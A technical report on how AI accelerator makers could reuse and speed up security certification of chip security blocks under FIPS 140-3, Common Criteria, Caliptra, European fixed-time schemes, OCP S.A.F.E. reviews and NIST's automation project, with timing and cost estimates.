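Recent cases are biased toward fast ones for another reason. A module that entered the government stage in August 2026 could have a certificate by the end of November only if it moved quickly, as Vera did. Slower modules from the same month were still in progress, as was SafeLogic's post-quantum module from May. Vera's 94 days are therefore closer to the best case than the typical one, and waiting times may have fallen less than these cases suggest.

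The lab stage is harder to measure because listing is voluntary. Only the H100 and Apple's version 18.3 key store have a lab date, an approximate submission date and a certificate date. Vendors that want to keep a launch secret have a reason to stay off the lab list, and they may also be the ones that start testing before a product ships. If so, testing before release is more common than the list suggests.

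The largest gap in the data comes from companies that never apply for certification. The release table for NVIDIA, AMD, Google and AWS contains 13 accelerators that were shipping or available to cloud customers by the end of November 2026. Only the H100 appears by name on any of the lists. The other 12 have no lag to measure, and for most of them the most likely reason is that nobody has asked for a certificate.

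## Designing the chip so that the next generation can reuse a certificate

The middle estimate of 15 months for a FIPS 140-3 validation is for a chip that a lab examines from scratch. Most of an accelerator changes between generations, but the parts that store keys and check firmware do not have to. A vendor could put those parts in a small security block, certify it once and build it unchanged into every new chip. The lab would then only have to confirm that the block still works in each new chip.

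### Choosing the boundary

Lawlor (2025) advises vendors to choose the smallest usable boundary. The table shows how the choice affects reuse.

| Boundary | What makes a new certificate necessary | What the certificate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole card | A new GPU, memory type or board | The host computer and the links to other cards |
| GPU package | A new GPU chip, or more chips in the package | The rest of the card, including any separate security chip |
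| Security block inside the GPU | A new GPU chip, though a shortened procedure may be enough | The compute cores, the counters and most of the firmware |
| Separate security chip | A new version of the security chip | Everything in the GPU |

The number of chips in a package matters much less if the certification boundary is drawn around a block inside each chip. If the boundary is drawn around the package, even Rubin Ultra would need new tests, because it has four GPU chips where Rubin has two.

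A separate security chip is the easiest to reuse, because the vendor can put the same part on each new card and keep its certificate. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty*, an article on Google's research site, describes Google's TPU v5p as "Titan-backed", after the company's own security chip. But a separate chip communicates with the accelerator over wires on the board, where the owner can intercept or alter the signals. If the security circuitry were inside the GPU, the owner would have to open the package to do the same.

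NVIDIA's H100 has no single block to certify because several small processors share the root of trust's work. This was also a formal obstacle until February 2026, when NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026) introduced a rule that lets a vendor put several such blocks from one chip on the same certificate if they meet NIST's conditions. NVIDIA could therefore keep a divided design, but it would have to keep all of those processors stable.

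### What a certified block leaves unproved

A certified block can sign a usage report with wrong figures. Reusing the block makes this more likely, because the counter that supplies the figures sits beside compute cores that change with each generation while the block stays the same. If the next generation adds a number format and the counter misses operations in that format, the block will sign a total that is too low.

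If the vendor moved the counter inside the boundary, the block would no longer be stable, because the counter has to match the compute cores, which change with every architecture. It may be better to certify the stable block under FIPS 140-3 and have a lab check the counter separately for each architecture, for example in a small Common Criteria evaluation.

Limits on computation have the same weakness, because the circuit that stops the cores is outside the block. A designer can make this circuit easier to check by keeping it simple, for instance by using a single signal that the cores need to run. The lab would still have to check it in each new chip, because the layout around it changes.

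Reuse therefore works best for functions that do not depend on the compute cores, such as storing keys, checking firmware signatures and signing attestation reports. These functions provide much of what a buyer needs for confidential computing, but less of what a regulator needs for reliable usage reports.

### Moving a block to a new chip under FIPS 140-3

NIST calls a security block inside a larger chip a sub-chip cryptographic subsystem. The idea predates FIPS 140-3. Qualcomm (2022) describes its Secure Processing Unit, validated under FIPS 140-2, as a sub-chip in the Snapdragon 8cx Gen 3 laptop processor.

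Once a block has a certificate, the vendor can submit a "port", NIST's procedure for moving the block to another chip. The May 2025 edition of NIST's management manual sets out the work:

1. The lab verifies that nothing relevant to security has changed in the block. The vendor may change code only where the new chip requires it, for example in compiler settings, and may not fix unrelated bugs at the same time.
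2. If the block contains its own entropy source, NIST has to validate that source in the new chip before the lab submits the port.
3. The lab repeats the algorithm tests if the vendor has recompiled the block's circuit description for a different part. It can skip them if it ran the original tests in a simulator and the circuit description is unchanged.
4. The lab runs NIST's full set of regression tests on the block in the manufactured chip. These tests check that functions that worked before still work.
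5. The lab checks the new chip's interfaces, version control, user guidance and physical security.
6. The vendor writes a new security policy, and the CMVP issues a new certificate that names the new chip.

The regression tests require silicon, so a vendor can't finish a port while the chip exists only as a design. The port also has to start from a completed validation that is still active. If the first chip's block is still in the government queue when the second chip ships, the port to the second chip has to wait.

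The port procedure refers only to level 1 physical security, which does not require tamper evidence. That is a problem for accelerators whose owners may attack them. A vendor that wants to match the H100's level 2 should ask the CMVP in advance whether a port is enough. In September 2025, NIST added guidance on reusing physical test evidence, and in April 2026 it added text on reusing evidence about memory that cannot be rewritten. Both should help with a root of trust, which typically keeps its first code and its keys in such memory.

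If the block itself changes, the vendor needs an "update" or a full submission. An update is allowed if less than 30% of the block's security features have changed. NIST applies the limit separately to algorithms, keys and other sensitive data, services, self-tests and internal security states. For example, a vendor that changes two of a block's ten services has changed 20% of them, which is within the limit for services. A vendor can combine an update with a port to put a slightly revised block into a new chip with one submission.

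| Submission | Permitted security changes | Expiry date | Government queue | NIST's basic fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | None | Same as the original certificate | Separate, with less review expected | $2,500 |
| Update | Less than 30% in each category | Five years from the new certificate | Main queue | $5,500 |
| Full submission | Any | Five years from the new certificate | Main queue | $16,000–19,000 |

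The inherited expiry date limits how long a vendor can keep porting. If NVIDIA reused Vera's security controller in Feynman, and the controller qualified for a port, Feynman's certificate would expire in November 2031, five years after Vera's was issued and about three years after Feynman's planned release. An update can reset the date even if the controller has not changed, but the controller then has to meet all of NIST's current guidance, whereas a port mostly has to meet only the requirements from the original validation.

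The entropy source is probably the hardest part to move to a new chip, because it depends on electrical noise in the physical circuit. NIST charges $2,500 to add a new environment to an existing entropy certificate and $5,500 for a new entropy source. From January 2027, it will require vendors to evaluate physical noise sources under several operating conditions. A vendor can reuse an entropy certificate in its other products if the source is portable to them. Intel's *FIPS 140 Certification*, for example, lists a separate certificate, E57, for the company's random number generator.

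NIST expects ports to move faster than submissions in the main queue but gives no times. Its public list of modules in the government stage includes ports but doesn't label them, so outsiders can't use it to calculate an average turnaround for ports.

AMD's record shows that using the same kind of block does not guarantee a quick certificate. In sec-certs' 2026 copy of the list, its security coprocessors for the Granite Ridge and Phoenix2 processors are separate entries, both pending review, although Granite Ridge went on sale in August 2024. AMD may have submitted these modules late, or they may not have been ports. But the lag was much shorter for its Turin server processors than for Genoa, as one would expect if AMD reused some of its earlier work.

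Smaller chip makers can buy a root of trust that has already been validated. Rambus sells one, the RT-660, and claims that its FIPS 140-3 certificate significantly reduces the time a customer needs to get a certificate for its own chip. The claim is plausible for documents and design work, but Rambus has a commercial interest in making it. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Navigating FIPS 140-3*, the supplier can pass on evidence, such as descriptions of the block's services and key handling, and instructions for reproducing the conditions in which it measured the entropy source. The customer still has to have its own chip tested.

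### Composite evaluation under Common Criteria

Smart-card makers have long reused security evaluations. A bank card contains a security chip from one company and software from another, and the same chip may carry many applications. Composite evaluation lets a lab assess the software without repeating the work on the chip. The 2022 edition of Common Criteria includes a package of requirements for this kind of evaluation.

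First, a lab evaluates the chip and its cryptographic library, which together form the platform. Besides its normal report, the lab writes a summary for later evaluators, covering the attacks it tried and the precautions the software must take. A second lab then checks that the software takes those precautions and that its security claims are compatible with the platform's. It also attacks the combined product, which can be unsafe even when the chip and software are each safe, if the software uses the chip incorrectly.

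Under the rules that European certification bodies apply to smart cards, a lab can normally rely on a platform's evaluation report for 18 months. After that, someone must reassess the platform against the latest attacks. A composite evaluation can therefore depend on old design work but not on an old vulnerability search. FIPS 140-3 is much more lenient and allows a port more than four years after the original validation if the certificate is still active.

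Composite evaluation suits accelerators with a separate security chip better than those with a security block built into the GPU. In a smart card, the platform stays physically the same while the software changes. Similarly, a vendor could certify a separate security chip once and have a lab evaluate each accelerator's licence-checking firmware on top of it. If NVIDIA instead copies a security block into a new GPU, the block is in new silicon, so the lab has to examine the hardware again.

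The security chip or block could also be evaluated against the collaborative profile for dedicated security components, one of the closest profiles to a root of trust. An international technical community, the DSC iTC, maintains the profile. A certificate based on it can be recognised more widely in other countries than an EAL4 certificate without a profile. A supporting document specifies how the evaluator must check each security requirement, such as those on key management. The community has drafted version 2.0 of this document, so a block certified under the first version may face different tests next time.

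A security chip that the vendor sells as a separate product would also be more likely to satisfy NIAP's rule about core functionality, because its main purpose is to store and protect keys.

### Caliptra

Caliptra is a shared attempt to build a stable root of trust for data-center chips. Microsoft says it founded the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. The four companies publish the circuit design and firmware as open source through the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project. The *Caliptra* specification is intended for the main chip in any device in a cloud platform, which would include accelerators.

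The companies behind the project are also large buyers of chips. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an early report based on conversations with engineers, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require the block in all compute, networking and storage-controller chips for their data centers. If they do, accelerator makers will have to include it to sell to them, even if no regulator requires it.

It is unclear which accelerators contain Caliptra today. When the companies finalised version 1.0 in April 2024, they expected the first chips in 2026, according to Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024). Older accelerators use other designs, such as NVIDIA's own security processors in Hopper. Industry interest continues, since engineers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA were on the programme for Caliptra and related sessions at an industry conference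 in October 2026, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026). One topic was attestation for whole packages, which matters for accelerators made of several chips.

There is also no clear sign that any chip with Caliptra inside has a government certificate. In its slides, CHIPS Alliance (2025) calls the design "NIST CAVP ready and CMVP capable", meaning it is prepared for algorithm tests and can go through validation. Neither phrase means a lab has validated anything. The slides also mention independent audits of the circuits, the permanent boot code and the firmware. These audits may well find flaws that a FIPS lab would miss, but a federal agency can't accept them in place of a certificate.

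The larger concern for reuse is how often and how much Caliptra changes. It has gone from version 1.0 to 2.0 and 2.1 since April 2024. Version 2.0 added support for post-quantum cryptography. According to Microsoft, version 2.1 includes two post-quantum algorithms with countermeasures against side-channel attacks, which extract keys from a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. It also manages keys for encrypted storage and includes a new security subsystem. New algorithms and services rule out a port, and together they could easily exceed the 30% limit for an update.

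Caliptra may only be going through a busy early period. Any root of trust designed before the post-quantum standards will need new algorithms at some point, including an accelerator maker's own design. But a vendor that wants to reuse a Caliptra certificate should stay with one version for several chips, even when the project releases a better one.

Two chips with the same version of Caliptra are not identical. CHIPS Alliance's slides show the shared core inside a wrapper that contains memory, fuses for permanent data and the noise source. Each chip maker has to implement these parts in its own manufacturing process. The chips share the core's design and much of its documentation, but not the physical properties that a lab has to test.

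The slides also show the limits of Caliptra's attestation. Caliptra starts at the same time as the chip's own root of trust, which sends it measurements of the software the chip loads. Caliptra can then sign those measurements with a well-protected key, but if they were false, a certificate covering only Caliptra would not reveal it.

### Three yearly chips with one block

Suppose a vendor ships a new accelerator in months 0, 12 and 24, and each contains the same security block. A full FIPS 140-3 validation takes 15 months and costs $300,000, as in the earlier estimates, and validation work on each chip starts the day it ships.

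The figures for a port have to be guesses. Four months in the lab would cover the regression tests and a new entropy validation, which took Geomys about three months. The government stage might take two months, slightly less than the quickest full review among the hardware cases. The algorithm tests cost at least $100,000 in a full validation, and the lab may have to repeat them, so $150,000 per port seems reasonable.

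| | Three full validations | One full validation and two ports |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three durations | 45 months | 27 months |
| Total cost | $900,000 | $600,000 |
| NIST's basic fees, included in the total | $64,500 | $31,500 |
| Certification lag, first chip | 15 months | 15 months |
| Certification lag, second and third chips | 15 months | 6 months |
| Third chip's certificate expires | 75 months after first shipment | 51 months after first shipment |

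NIST's fees in the table are for level 1 and include the entropy source. The ports save $300,000, which hardly matters to a large vendor, but the nine months saved matter much more. If each chip sells evenly for 24 months, 75% of its sales are still ahead when a port is finished, compared with 38% for a full validation. If a newer chip replaces it after 12 months, the shares are 50% and zero. Minimum coverage rises from 31% to 63% once every new chip gets its certificate within six months.

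The first chip gains nothing, and its validation has to finish before the lab can submit a port. In this example, it finishes in month 15, and the lab is ready to submit the second chip's port in month 16. If the first validation took as long as the H100's 29 months, the second chip wouldn't get its certificate until month 31, a lag of 19 months. A vendor with a slow first validation might do better to submit the second chip for full validation.

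A port that starts before shipment could finish in time even for a strict regulator. Rubin was in production about seven months before the first racks shipped, which is long enough for a six-month port. But NVIDIA would have needed a certified block to start from, and the public lists show none that it could have moved unchanged into Rubin.

The earlier expiry date reduces the benefit. The third chip's certificate expires 51 months after the first shipment, when the oldest units have up to 21 months of service left. An update before month 75 would solve this for NIST's basic fee of $5,500 plus the cost of the tests. But if NIST's requirements had become stricter by then, the block might no longer pass without changes.

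Under Common Criteria, a separate security chip would save the most. Three full EAL4 evaluations at 18 months and $750,000 each would total 54 months and $2.25 million. If the security chip stayed unchanged, it would need only one evaluation for all three accelerators, plus any composite evaluation of the firmware. If the platform report were finished in month 18, evaluators could rely on it until month 36, so the third accelerator could probably use it, but a fourth would need a reassessment.

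The comparison depends on the block staying unchanged for at least two years. If the vendor had to revise the block for the third chip, that chip would need an update and would go through the main queue. It would spend six months in the lab and six in the government stage, for a total lag of 12 months, only three less than a full validation.

### New silicon can behave differently

A circuit description can stay the same while the physical circuit changes. When a vendor moves a block to a smaller manufacturing process, software lays out the transistors and wires again, and the new layout may leak more about the keys through power use or electromagnetic emissions. A new package can also make these signals easier or harder to measure.

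NIST's port procedure deals with only part of this problem. The lab must test the manufactured block and the new entropy source, which should reveal faults in their normal operation, but it doesn't have to take new side-channel measurements. A block could therefore keep its certificate even if an attacker with a probe could read its keys more easily than before.

A vendor can do its own leakage measurements on the first samples of each new chip. This is much less work than a full evaluation, because the engineers already know which operations handle keys. Countermeasures in the circuit design, like those in Caliptra 2.1, carry over when the block is reused, though the vendor has to check that they still work in the new layout. Refreshes should be the easiest case. If Rubin Ultra uses the same GPU chip as Rubin, the block's layout is identical and only the package differs.

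A port alone gives too little assurance to a regulator who worries about owners attacking their own chips. The regulator could accept the port for the block's functions and ask for a separate side-channel test on each new manufacturing process. Common Criteria labs that evaluate smart cards already have the equipment for these tests.

### A flaw in a shared block

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published *EUCLEAK*, an attack on the cryptographic library in Infineon's security chips. One step of the library's digital signature process, a modular inversion, took an amount of time that depended on secret data. Roche spent a few minutes recording the electromagnetic emissions of a YubiKey, a small device for secure logins, and used the timing differences to recover its signing key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level Common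 Criteria evaluations.

The attack requires physical access to the device and roughly $11,000 of equipment. That is a serious obstacle for someone who steals a login key, but not for an accelerator owner who wants to forge usage reports, because the owner already has the chip and as much time as they need.

EUCLEAK shows that 80 evaluations of products with the same library are not 80 independent searches for flaws. Composite evaluation is meant to let labs rely on earlier results, and when labs did re-examine the library, they probably used similar methods. For the same reasons, a long list of certified chips that share a block would be weak evidence that the block is secure.

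A flaw's administrative effects could also spread quickly. If the CMVP moves a block's certificate to the historical list, the certificate of any module that formally embeds the block moves there as well. A port has its own certificate, but a flaw in the original block would probably be in every port. NIST can leave a certificate active while the vendor corrects the problem, and a regulator would need a similar rule to keep the whole fleet from losing certification in a day.

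A shared block makes failures less frequent but much larger, so separate designs are not necessarily safer. Suppose that any one design has a 10% chance of a serious flaw and that three vendors have equal shares of the market. If they share one block, there is a 10% chance that all their chips are affected. If they use three independent blocks, the chance that at least one vendor has a flaw rises to 27%, but the chance that all three do falls to 0.1%. The average share of affected chips is 10% either way.

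A shared block may also be less likely to contain a flaw, since several companies examine it. Openness should help too, because anyone can read Caliptra's design. Without measuring a chip, a reviewer could spot a calculation whose duration depends on a secret key. Infineon's library was secret, so Roche had to work out how it operated before he could attack it. The Caliptra project can also assign official identification numbers to its own vulnerabilities, which helps all the companies that use the block respond to the same report.

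None of this helps much if the vendor can't fix chips already in use. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, replaced Infineon's library in newer firmware, but customers could not install that firmware on keys they already owned. An accelerator's security block should therefore keep as much of its cryptography as practical in firmware that operators can update, except where speed or protection requires a circuit. A regulator would also be safer if the largest vendors did not all depend on the same block.

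## Starting the evaluation earlier and making it shorter

Reusing a block saves time only from the second chip onwards. To speed up certification of the first chip, or of a later one with a heavily redesigned block, the vendor can start the evaluation while still designing the chip or choose a shorter kind of check.

### What a lab can check before the chip exists

Engineers begin a chip project by defining the architecture, which is what the chip will do and how its parts will connect. They then write the circuit description, simulate it and turn it into a physical layout. At tape-out they send the finished layout to the factory, which returns the first working chips, known as first silicon, a few months later. The engineers test these chips and correct any faults before volume production starts.

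Much of a FIPS 140-3 validation can be done without a finished chip. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST guide, sorts the standard's 567 test requirements by the evidence they require. Some need only documents or source code, but about half require the tester to run or handle the module. A lab could check the other half before the chip exists, though it would later have to confirm that the finished chip matches the paperwork.

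Simulation can replace silicon for only a few tests. The CMVP prohibits simulators and emulators for operational testing, in which the lab uses the module through its real interfaces. It allows them for some tests of error states if the lab explains why it can't force the real module into the error. It also allows a simulator for algorithm tests if the module's normal interfaces don't give access to the cryptographic circuits, as is common in large chips.

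The table places each task at the earliest stage where its evidence exists. Chip makers rarely publish such schedules, so the months are assumptions, except for the seven months of volume production before shipment, which match Rubin's schedule.

| Stage | Months before first volume shipment | FIPS 140-3 work | Common Criteria work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 36 to 28 | Choice of boundary and security level | Security target |
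| Circuit design | 28 to 15 | Design documents, source-code review, simulated algorithm tests | Design documents, code review, audits of design sites |
| Fabrication of the first chips | 15 to 11 | Security policy, test equipment | User guidance, test plan, factory audits |
| First silicon and corrections | 11 to 7 | Operational tests, physical tests, entropy measurements | Functional tests, fault and side-channel attacks |
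| Volume production | 7 to 0 | Last lab tests, government stage | Last lab tests, certification body's review |

Some preparations have to be made before first silicon. A lab may use special equipment or a modified version of the module to trigger an error, but it must not change the code or circuitry whose response it is testing. If the chip needs extra circuits for feeding in test data or triggering errors, the engineers have to include them before tape-out.

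An early review also makes flaws cheaper to fix. For roots of trust and similar blocks, the security company IOActive (2026) recommends checking the circuit description for the necessary countermeasures as well as attacking the physical chip. If reviewers find a missing countermeasure before tape-out, engineers can add it by editing the description, whereas the same correction after tape-out may require new silicon.

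Early chips are scarce, and a vendor may not want to send them to an outside lab. Under the NIST guide, the lab's staff can instead test the module remotely or watch the vendor's staff test it in a controlled lab environment. The firmware may be a greater obstacle. The certificate lists a firmware version, so the vendor has to freeze the code inside the boundary months before launch, when engineers are usually still changing it.

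### Whether the smart-card claim applies to accelerators

According to an undated slide from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a "concurrent" Common Criteria evaluation takes about one month longer than development. The slide doesn't name a type of product, but it cites more than 200 billion units over 20 years, at an evaluation cost of far less than one euro each, which fits smart cards and similar cheap chips much better than servers or software. It gives no data or method, so the one-month figure is best read as what an experienced vendor can achieve.

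Smart-card makers have advantages that accelerator makers lack. Banks and governments commonly require a certificate before they buy, so smart-card makers plan each product around the evaluation. They work repeatedly with the same labs, under requirements that change slowly, and can reuse documents and site audits. The site audit reports for NVIDIA's DRIVE OS, by contrast, came at the very end of the evaluation. An accelerator maker could do site audits during circuit design, but its first concurrent evaluation would probably still finish more than a month after development ends.

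Even an experienced vendor can't realistically finish a FIPS 140-3 validation in one month, because the CMVP's review can take up to three months and can't overlap with the lab's tests.

But an accelerator doesn't need a certificate within a month of the end of development, because the vendor still has to produce the chips and build them into servers. If that took seven months, as it did for Rubin, a concurrent evaluation could finish five or six months after development ended, still before the first customer received a rack.

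A vendor that starts early may pay to test a design that it later changes, but repeating the tests costs very little compared with a month of sales.

### Working backwards from the launch date

Suppose a regulator wants the FIPS 140-3 certificate at launch, on the day of the first volume shipment. The government stage takes six months in the middle estimate, so the lab has to submit its report six months before launch. The lab needs nine months for its own work, so it has to start 15 months before launch, at tape-out in this example. It spends the first four months on documents and source code, while the factory makes the first chips. It then has five months to test the silicon, which is enough for a three-month entropy validation.

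This only works if the first silicon is good enough to sell. Suppose engineers find a fault two months after it arrives, and they can correct it by changing the chip's wiring layers. They need a month to redesign the wiring, and the factory needs three to make new chips. The corrected chips arrive five months before launch. The lab has to repeat the tests that the change may have affected, which means nearly all the silicon tests if the fault is in the security block. Three months for this would be fast but possible, since the documents and test equipment are ready.

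| Event | First silicon is final | One revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lab starts on documents and code | 15 months before launch | 15 months before launch |
| First silicon arrives | 11 months before launch | 11 months before launch |
| Final silicon arrives | 11 months before launch | 5 months before launch |
| Lab submits its report | 6 months before launch | 2 months before launch |
| Certificate | At launch | 4 months after launch |
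| Sales still to come, if sales last 24 months | 100% | 83% |
| Minimum coverage | 100% | 73% |

Even with the revision, the result is far better than the 38% of sales and 31% minimum coverage from starting the evaluation on launch day. If the government stage took three months, as it did for NVIDIA's Vera module, the certificate would arrive one month after launch. If the revision also delayed the launch, the lag would be shorter.

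Starting on the documents even earlier would not help if the chip has to be revised. The last tests have to wait for the final silicon, and everything after that depends on the speed of the lab and the CMVP. A vendor can only protect itself by keeping the security block stable, so that a fault elsewhere in the chip doesn't force the lab to repeat its work on that block.

A revision is worse if engineers find the fault after the lab has submitted its report, because the module in the government queue is then no longer the one the vendor will sell. The vendor can withdraw the module and retest, or let the validation continue and then apply for an update. If it waits to update, it may briefly hold a certificate for a chip that no customer can buy.

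The same calendar also works for a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4. If the evaluation takes 18 months, the middle estimate, the vendor has to start work on the security target three months before tape-out. In jtsec's plan, just over four months pass between the first functional test and the end of the certification body's review. That leaves almost seven months for hardware attacks and corrections if the first silicon is final, but less than a month if it needs one revision, which is too little for a root of trust that has to withstand attacks by its owner.

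Both schedules work only if the vendor commits to certification before tape-out. To follow the FIPS schedule for the H100, NVIDIA would have had to start 31 months earlier than it did.

### Fixed-time evaluation in Europe

In a full evaluation, the lab continues until it has checked every requirement. A fixed-time evaluation limits the effort in advance, and the evaluators do the most useful tests they can within that limit. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, runs one called the CSPN, or first-level security certification. ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2023) caps the workload at 60 person-days, which two evaluators working full time would use up in six weeks.

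Getting a certificate takes longer than the lab work alone. According to ANSSI, the agency took an average of three-quarters of a month to a month to register a request in 2016 and 2017. In the first half of 2016, the certificate came an average of 1.4 months after the lab's first report. With six weeks of testing, the total is about four months, a quarter of the middle estimate for FIPS 140-3. The figures are old, and the standard deviation of the wait after the lab's report was larger than its average, so some products must have waited much longer.

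Germany (BSZ, or accelerated security certification), Spain (LINCE) and the Netherlands (BSPA) have similar schemes. Experts from all these schemes helped write a common European method, EN 17640, which is compatible with all of them, according to CEN-CENELEC's *New EN 17640 helps evaluate the cybersecurity of ICT products* (2022). An amended edition has been valid since 15 July 2026, according to EVS's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2026).

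EN 17640 provides a set of evaluation tasks, and each scheme selects the ones it needs and sets their parameters, so there is no single time limit for every product. *Fixed time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (CEN-CENELEC, 2021), a draft of the standard, includes tasks for checking that the documents are complete, evaluating the security target, testing whether the product does what it should, looking for known vulnerabilities, penetration testing and analysing cryptography at two levels of depth. It also gives example acceptance criteria for secure boot, cryptography and updates, which are central functions of an accelerator's root of trust. The lab has to defend its results orally as well as in writing, so the certification body can question the evaluators directly.

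The method can include reviewing development documents, but its tasks don't include audits of the vendor's sites. A larger omission is that it tests less deeply. At EAL4, evaluators attacked DRIVE OS for three weeks, only through software. If two evaluators did that work, it took 30 person-days, or half of the CSPN limit, not counting any time for reading design documents or attacking hardware. Fault attacks on a new chip could use up the other half, because the evaluators first have to find the right moment and place to disturb it.

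A fixed-time certificate therefore shows that a skilled team failed to defeat the product in a few weeks. That is useful evidence that an accelerator can resist thieves or remote attackers, who may also have limited time, but weak evidence that it can resist its owner, who has no such limit.

A CSPN or BSZ certificate also doesn't replace a FIPS validation for a US agency. It is unclear whether any accelerator has been through either scheme. About 9% of the CSPN certificates in ANSSI's old statistics were for hardware and embedded software, so that scheme is at least open to this general kind of product. A European regulator could accept either certificate as a first check at launch and ask for a full evaluation later.

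### Firmware reviews for data-center hardware

Large cloud companies already pay outside experts to examine the firmware of the devices they buy. Each company used to order its own reviews, and the results usually stayed with that company. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-center hardware, introduced a common framework called S.A.F.E. The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists GPUs and accelerators among the many kinds of devices that are eligible.

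Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from the viewpoint of NCC Group, one of the approved reviewers. The vendor hands over design documents and circuit schematics, and gives the reviewers access to its engineers. The reviewers agree on a threat model and then work through up to three scopes, each of which builds on the one before:

- **Scope 1:** flaws that would let an attacker compromise a single component, which the reviewers look for partly by reading source code.
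- **Scope 2:** weaknesses in how the components of a device trust one another.
- **Scope 3:** resistance to physical attacks, including fault injection and side-channel measurements.

The vendor then fixes the problems, and the reviewers test the fixes. If the vendor asks, the reviewers write a short public report on that combination of product and firmware. For the next firmware release, they focus on the changes.

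Scope 3 comes closest to what a regulator needs. In one recent review, NCC Group injected faults into a device's main chip to bypass its secure boot firmware checks, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible. An owner could try the same attack on an accelerator's licence check. Level 2 of FIPS 140-3 doesn't require tests against fault injection, so a S.A.F.E. review can be more demanding than Level 2 certification in this respect.

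The main weakness of these reviews is that they have no pass mark. A report may list problems that the vendor never fixed, and the reader has to decide whether they matter. The vendor also controls publication, so a missing report could mean a bad result or no review at all. Reviewers can refuse to issue a report if the vendor gave them too little information, but no government body checks their work. A regulator could partly address these weaknesses by requiring vendors to publish every report.

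The framework also lacked specific requirements for each type of device until the Open Compute Project released S.O.L.I.D. in January 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. A vendor can design to these requirements from the start and have reviewers check the result at the end.

The Microsoft blog post *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) names AMD among the first companies to prototype a short public report, for its Instinct MI300X accelerator. The post appeared in October 2023, two months before AMD launched the MI300X. This suggests that a review can keep pace with a release, though a prototype report is not proof of a complete review. It is unclear how many other accelerator makers have followed.

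A customer can also use the reports with attestation, by comparing the firmware named in an accelerator's attestation report with the list of firmware that reviewers have examined. At the time of Microsoft's post, Intel was preparing to demonstrate this for server firmware. A regulator could use the same method to find chips that run unreviewed firmware.

| Check | Limit on effort | Result | Main omissions | Accelerators |
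|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPN | 60 person-days | Government certificate | Long hardware attacks, site audits | None confirmed |
| BSZ and other EN 17640 schemes | Set by each scheme | Government certificate | Depends on the tasks chosen | None confirmed |
| S.A.F.E., scopes 1 and 2 | No fixed limit | Report without a pass mark | Physical attacks, government review | AMD MI300X, prototype report, scope unclear |
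| S.A.F.E., all scopes | No fixed limit | Report without a pass mark | Government review | None confirmed |

### NIST's automation project

Vendors that need a FIPS certificate can't choose a shorter check, but NIST is trying to shorten the required one. The lab's report is largely free-form. Two reports on the same module can differ in test methods, level of detail and even the requirements they include, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* of the project. Reviewers lose time working out what a lab did and asking for what it left out.

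NIST has developed a server that accepts structured evidence instead, together with test labs and companies that include Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft. A submission has five steps:

1. The lab registers the module and describes its type, security level and features.
2. The server returns a list of the requirements that apply to it.
3. The lab sends evidence for each requirement, individually or in batches, and the server checks it for gaps.
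4. The lab sends the contents of the public security policy, and the server builds the document from them.
5. The lab requests publication, which starts the CMVP's formal review.

The list in the second step is much shorter than the full standard. Of the 567 requirements, 427 apply to hardware at level 2 and 340 at level 1. For a module on a single chip, only 15 of the 82 physical-security requirements apply at level 2, compared with 36 at level 3. Further questions remove more requirements, including up to 29 if the module has no bypass mode, which lets data pass through unencrypted.

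These reductions save less work than they appear to, because a lab never had to test features that a module doesn't have. They do spare the lab and the reviewer from having to settle which requirements apply. The automatic checks are also fairly shallow. For many of the document requirements, the server only has to confirm that the lab has pointed to the right entry in the security policy. Later tests and the people who read the source code have to check whether the entry is true.

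atsec's *Now is the Time* reported in 2025 that the project had a working demonstration server open to all vendors and labs. The server generated a list of requirements for each module, checked algorithm and entropy certificates against NIST's databases, and produced a finished security policy. Labs could also correct individual pieces of evidence during the review without resubmitting the whole file.

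Everyday use has come more slowly. The CMVP had already automated its algorithm tests and the processing of entropy data, and labs submit their results through a web application called WebCryptik. In April 2026, Celi and colleagues wrote that NIST was integrating the new server into the CMVP's production systems that year as the "front door" for submissions. atsec had earlier reported an expected date of March 2027, 18 months after the project ended in September 2025, but NIST then accelerated the plan. After the comment period on the draft guide closed in June 2026, NIST was still reviewing the responses. A vendor planning a submission for early 2027 should not rely on the new system to save time.

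People still have to do the slowest parts. The guide calls functional tests the hardest category to automate and excludes physical security tests from the project. A human reviewer also has to judge whether a submission makes sense as a whole, for example by noticing that a lab has submitted a network switch as a software module.

NIST has not published measurements of how much time the software saves. The guide describes what the software can do but doesn't compare validation times with and without it. A status report by Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) covers progress only up to September 2024.

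The public lists give a rough idea of the possible gain. On 30 November 2026, 13 modules were waiting for their labs to correct faults that the CMVP had found in its first quick check. The new server should catch many such faults before submission. Intel's network module spent 40 days with the lab during comment rounds. If better evidence had made all those comments unnecessary, Intel would have saved about six weeks, or less than a tenth of the 15-month middle estimate. The gain for other modules could be larger if reviewers also worked faster and the queue shrank.

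The first version will help new designs more than yearly refreshes, because the project covers only full submissions of new modules. Ports and updates to existing validations gain little for now, but NIST plans to add other types of submission later.

The new system suits concurrent evaluation because a lab can send evidence in pieces. It could submit the documents for an accelerator's root of trust before first silicon and learn at once if something was missing. But the formal review still starts only when the lab requests publication, after the last test on the final chip.

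### Where language models could save time

Language models could do some of the work that the fixed rules on NIST's server can't, though neither the guide nor atsec's account of the demonstration reports any results from such models. A vendor could use one to draft the security policy from its design documents, and a lab could use one to look for contradictions between the policy and the source code. Structured evidence would make both tasks easier, because each claim would already be linked to a requirement.

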